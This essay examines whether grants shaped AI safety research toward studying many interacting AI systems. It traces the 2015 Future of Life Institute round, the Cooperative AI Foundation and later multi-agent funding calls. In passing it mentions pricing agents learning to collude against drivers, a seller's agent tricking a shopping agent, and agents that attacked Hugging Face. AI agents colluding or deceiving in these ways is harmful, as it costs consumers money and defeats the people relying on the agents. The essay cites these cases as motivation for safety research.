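Funders have paid for research on many AI systems since at least 2015. But the main foundation devoted to this work opened only after the best-known research agendas were published, and one agenda's lead author helped found it. The idea came before the money, though funding has probably made many-system research larger.

A funder can change a field by choosing who enters it, by naming topics in a call for proposals, and by deciding whose grants to renew. Suppose a funder gives an economist her first grant in alignment research, and she continues to model many competitors. The field now does more many-system work because its membership has changed, which is a composition effect. Now suppose the funder offers $300,000 for work on how AI agents bargain, and a researcher who used to study the inside of one model applies. The field has the same members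 as before, and he may still expect one AI to dominate, but he now studies many. If the funder later renews only the grants on bargaining, people who study one system may leave, and it will look as if researchers have changed their minds.

### The 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, ran the first large round of grants for AI safety. Elon Musk gave it $10 million after leading AI researchers signed its open letter on keeping AI beneficial, so in this case agreement among researchers brought in the money. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and planned to give them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

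At least four of the 37 projects were about many AIs:

- David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard, wanted to find rules that would make large numbers of AIs with different owners behave well as a group.
- Adrian Weller, at Cambridge, proposed AI agents that police other AI agents.
- Michael Wellman studied how trading programs could destabilise financial markets.
- Francesca Rossi worked on ethical principles for decisions that people and machines make together.

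Parkes had the many-system framing when he applied. In his project summary, which appears in Kumar's profile *AI Researcher David Parkes* (2016), he imagines "a massive number of AIs" belonging to many different firms, individuals and governments. He planned to use mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. An auctioneer, for example, can choose rules that give bidders no reason to lie about how much they value a painting. Parkes asked how to reward each AI so that the whole group behaves well. The profile illustrates this with a self-driving car turning left across traffic, in which separate systems steer, brake and watch for obstacles. Those systems share one car and one owner, so the example is very different from a world of rival superintelligences.

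The institute was open to proposals from computer science, law, policy, economics and other fields, so Parkes probably chose his own topic. The grant's main effect was to bring him into AI safety, as the composition hypothesis predicts.

The round didn't obviously favour the many-system framing, though. Parkes's grant was $200,000 and Weller's was $50,000, as Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Adrian Weller*. The institute recommended $1.5 million, six times those two grants combined, for a strategy research centre under Bostrom. Most of the other projects were about a single AI system, or about law and policy. A list of the rejected proposals would be needed to tell whether the reviewers preferred either framing.

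The round also gave AI Impacts $49,310 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). The group's work included searching for past sudden jumps in technology. If its findings made someone less confident that a single AI would dominate, that person was persuaded by evidence that a grant had paid for.

Open Philanthropy reviewed its contribution in 2017. It thought the round had benefited the field by getting AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do on safety, but it was unsure how large this benefit was or how much of it was due to its own money. If the round recruited such people, most of them probably joined the field to study a single AI system.

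### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the best test of the funding hypothesis because it exists to support research on cooperation involving advanced AI. It was announced in *Nature* in May 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit (now Macroscopic Ventures), according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

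*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had come out the year before. Dafoe, its lead author, was on the foundation's first board, along with Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the paper, joined the board later. So people who already thought the problem mattered helped set up the foundation, and its grants can't have been the reason they wrote the paper. ARCHES and Clifton's agenda also came out before the foundation existed.

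Money may still have influenced the agendas, since somebody was paying the people who wrote them. If DeepMind had employed only image-recognition specialists, for example, its staff would probably not have co-written the Cooperative AI paper.

The founders' stated aim was to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. The donor said it supported this mission and that its own focus was research on improving the quality of life of future generations. Neither gave an expectation of many powerful AIs as a reason. Someone who thought a single dominant AI more likely could still fund this research in case they were wrong.

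The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which Vincent Conitzer leads at Carnegie Mellon University. The foundation's donor promised the lab another $3 million directly, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. The lab aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents.

This money seems to have made a difference. Conitzer's group, which received $3.5 million from two closely connected funders, has most of the positions that McAleese listed under multi-agent alignment.

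The Future of Life Institute had also funded Conitzer in 2015, for an AI system that could make plausible moral judgements. That project was about one AI, although he planned to use game theory to work out how it should weigh conflicting moral considerations. Six years later he had a grant to study many AIs. The funding may have influenced his choice of topic, but he brought game theory to both projects, and the later grant let him apply it to the kind of problem it was designed for. The grant probably made more difference to the postdocs and PhD students he could hire, some of whom might otherwise have worked on something else.

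The foundation similarly promised Oxford $200,000 in an early grant to support Christian Schroeder de Witt, who already worked mainly on training several AIs together. In both cases the foundation gave specialists more time and colleagues, and didn't need to persuade anybody to change subjects.

Its renewal terms could matter more. Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, students can apply to extend their funding each year if their research stays focused on cooperative AI. The foundation will generally not consider work on aligning one AI with one person. It also excludes work on helping people cooperate to build AI, which rules out much of the governance research on races between developers. A student who decided halfway through a PhD that aligning a single AI was more urgent would therefore probably lose the fellowship.

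But she wouldn't lose much, because the foundation has stopped paying tuition fees and living costs for the 2027 round. Fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. This may help somebody who has already chosen the topic, but few people would choose a thesis topic to get it.

### Multipolar and multi-agent calls

Other funders name the topic in their calls for proposals. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, listed "safe multipolar human AI scenarios" among its funding areas in *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* (November 2024). It asked for game theory about interactions between several humans, AIs or AGIs, and for ways to avoid collusion and deception.

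In a later call, the Foresight Institute named the area "safe multi-agent scenarios". The two names don't mean quite the same thing, because agents can interact even in a world that isn't multipolar, where they all answer to one government or company. By September 2026, the institute wanted AI systems to coordinate without giving all the power to "a single model, lab, or government", according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*. This is a preference about how many should hold power, and an applicant can share it while still expecting one company to win, or apply without sharing it.

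The largest of these calls came out in June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million in funding, offered jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, and supported by Google.org. The company said it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, but that millions of agents from different organisations would soon interact. Researchers can apply for grants of up to $300,000 or of $300,000 to $1 million, so the full amount would pay for at least ten projects.

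The funders also published their reasons. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, three papers inspired the call: *Distributional AGI Safety*, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and the thesis behind ARIA's "Scaling Trust" programme. All three came from organisations behind the call. As with the Cooperative AI Foundation, these organisations had made the argument first and then funded others to work on it.

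### How much of the money is it?

Two recent programmes for AI safety in general indicate the scale of funding. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months. In February 2026, the British government reported more than £27 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund run by its AI Security Institute (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Business Today gives this as about $34 million (*OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

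| Date | Funder or programme | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | About $7 million | AI safety in general; at least 4 of 37 projects on many AIs |
| 2021 | Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million commitment | Cooperation involving advanced AI |
| 2021 | Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | $500,000 from the foundation, $3 million from its donor | Game theory for AI agents |
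| 2025 | Foresight Institute | About $5 million a year | Four areas, one of them multi-agent scenarios |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million over five months | Technical AI safety |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | Over £27 million | AI alignment in general |
| June 2026 | Google DeepMind and partners | Up to $10 million | Many agents from different organisations |

The joint call would be about 12 per cent of the money in the three largest programmes of 2025 and 2026. This is a very rough guide to the share of all safety funding, because it leaves out what companies spend on their own research. The general programmes may also pay for some many-system work, since the Alignment Project, for instance, covers economics and game theory. The amounts can't simply be added up, because funders give to each other. For example, the Foresight Institute's *Safe Multi-Agent Scenarios*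 lists the Cooperative AI Foundation among its past projects.

At least 11 per cent of the projects in the 2015 round were about many AIs, which is close to the joint call's 12 per cent. The first figure is a share of projects and the second a share of dollars, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that funders used to ignore many-system work and then switched to it. Total funding has grown a great deal, and many-system research may have kept roughly the same share.

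The joint call also came too late to affect the 2025 review of technical research, in which work on aligning multiple AIs made up about 3 per cent of outputs. If money strongly influences what people study, that share should rise once the new grantees start to publish.

### Incentive or conviction?

If researchers changed mainly to get funding, those without grants should have changed less than those with them. The timing of the change in forecasts counts against this explanation. The August 2020 survey, in which 69 per cent of respondents said they had become less confident in the single-AI scenario, took place nine months before the Cooperative AI Foundation was announced. A few grants for many-system work already existed, but hardly enough to change the minds of about 50 people at a range of organisations.

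There is no comparable evidence for research topics. A good test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, but no funder seems to have published such a comparison. Suppose twenty researchers narrowly miss out on the 2026 call. If fifteen are still studying interactions between AIs two years later, they were probably convinced that the topic mattered. If only two are, funding probably determines what most of them work on. Some might be convinced but unable to afford the work, so they should also be asked what they would study if they could choose freely.

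Researchers might also drop the topic when their grants end. The foundation's grant to Conitzer's lab was due to run from 2021 to 2025, so the lab's later work will help show whether this happens. Living stipends for PhD fellows are ending too. If many of these students move to other topics after 2026, the stipends were probably keeping them on this one. But some may find work on projects funded by the new joint call, which would make the effect of losing the stipends harder to judge.

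A third sign would be researchers who describe their work in a funder's terms without sharing the funder's expectations. The 2026 funders will judge whether a proposal clearly engages with the intention behind their research agenda, so applicants have a reason to present existing work as multi-agent safety. A test of whether one model keeps its promises could become a study of "commitment between agents" with very little change to the experiment. Counting papers by title would then overstate how much research had changed.

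But a mismatch between topic and forecast doesn't prove that funding caused it. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received a grant to work on several problems in aligning superintelligent AI, including "flexible cooperation in multi-agent settings". MIRI framed alignment around a single system, but according to the grant summary, it had already started working on this problem before the grant.

### Filling a gap

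Funders say they are paying for work that would not otherwise happen. The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) gives priority to underexplored approaches. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks how likely it is that somebody else would soon do very similar research. Applicants to the 2026 call must identify a market, coordination or incentive failure that would stop companies from solving their problem. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told MIT Technology Review (2026) that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet", and that the company would like there to be one.

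This is a good reason to fund the work, and the counts of papers support it. But it also means that the funding hypothesis is partly right, because if the research would not have happened without the money, then the money increased the number of systems that researchers study. The reply shows only that funders had a good reason to want this increase.

### Do companies now have a reason to pay?

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues thought companies had weak incentives to work on multi-agent safety, partly because it is hard to blame any one company when several companies' systems cause harm together. That difficulty doesn't arise when all the agents come from one company. Once OpenAI had traced the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it was clear that they were OpenAI's. A company that sells thousands of agents to the same customer also has an obvious commercial reason to find out how those agents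 affect each other.

It also has a reason to protect its agents from other people's agents. If a seller's agent tricks a shopping agent into paying too much, the customer will probably complain to the company that supplied the shopping agent. Google DeepMind has studied traps that could catch AI agents in hostile environments.

Companies have much less reason to work on harms that fall on people who aren't their customers. Suppose five petrol stations use AI agents to set their prices, and the agents learn to keep prices high without being told to. Drivers lose money, but the petrol stations, which pay for the agents, gain. A company that fixed the problem would make its product less profitable for its customers.

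The 2026 funders make a similar distinction, expecting market forces to solve some of the problems but not others. Google DeepMind is one of these funders, so at least one AI company is now willing to support research that it doesn't expect the market to provide. It may still benefit, because people will be more willing to use agents if the agents they encounter are safe. Comparing the topics that companies study themselves with those they leave to outside researchers could show how much of the interest is commercial. If companies study tricks and breakdowns that hurt their own customers and leave price-fixing to academics, the wish to sell agents probably explains much of their interest.
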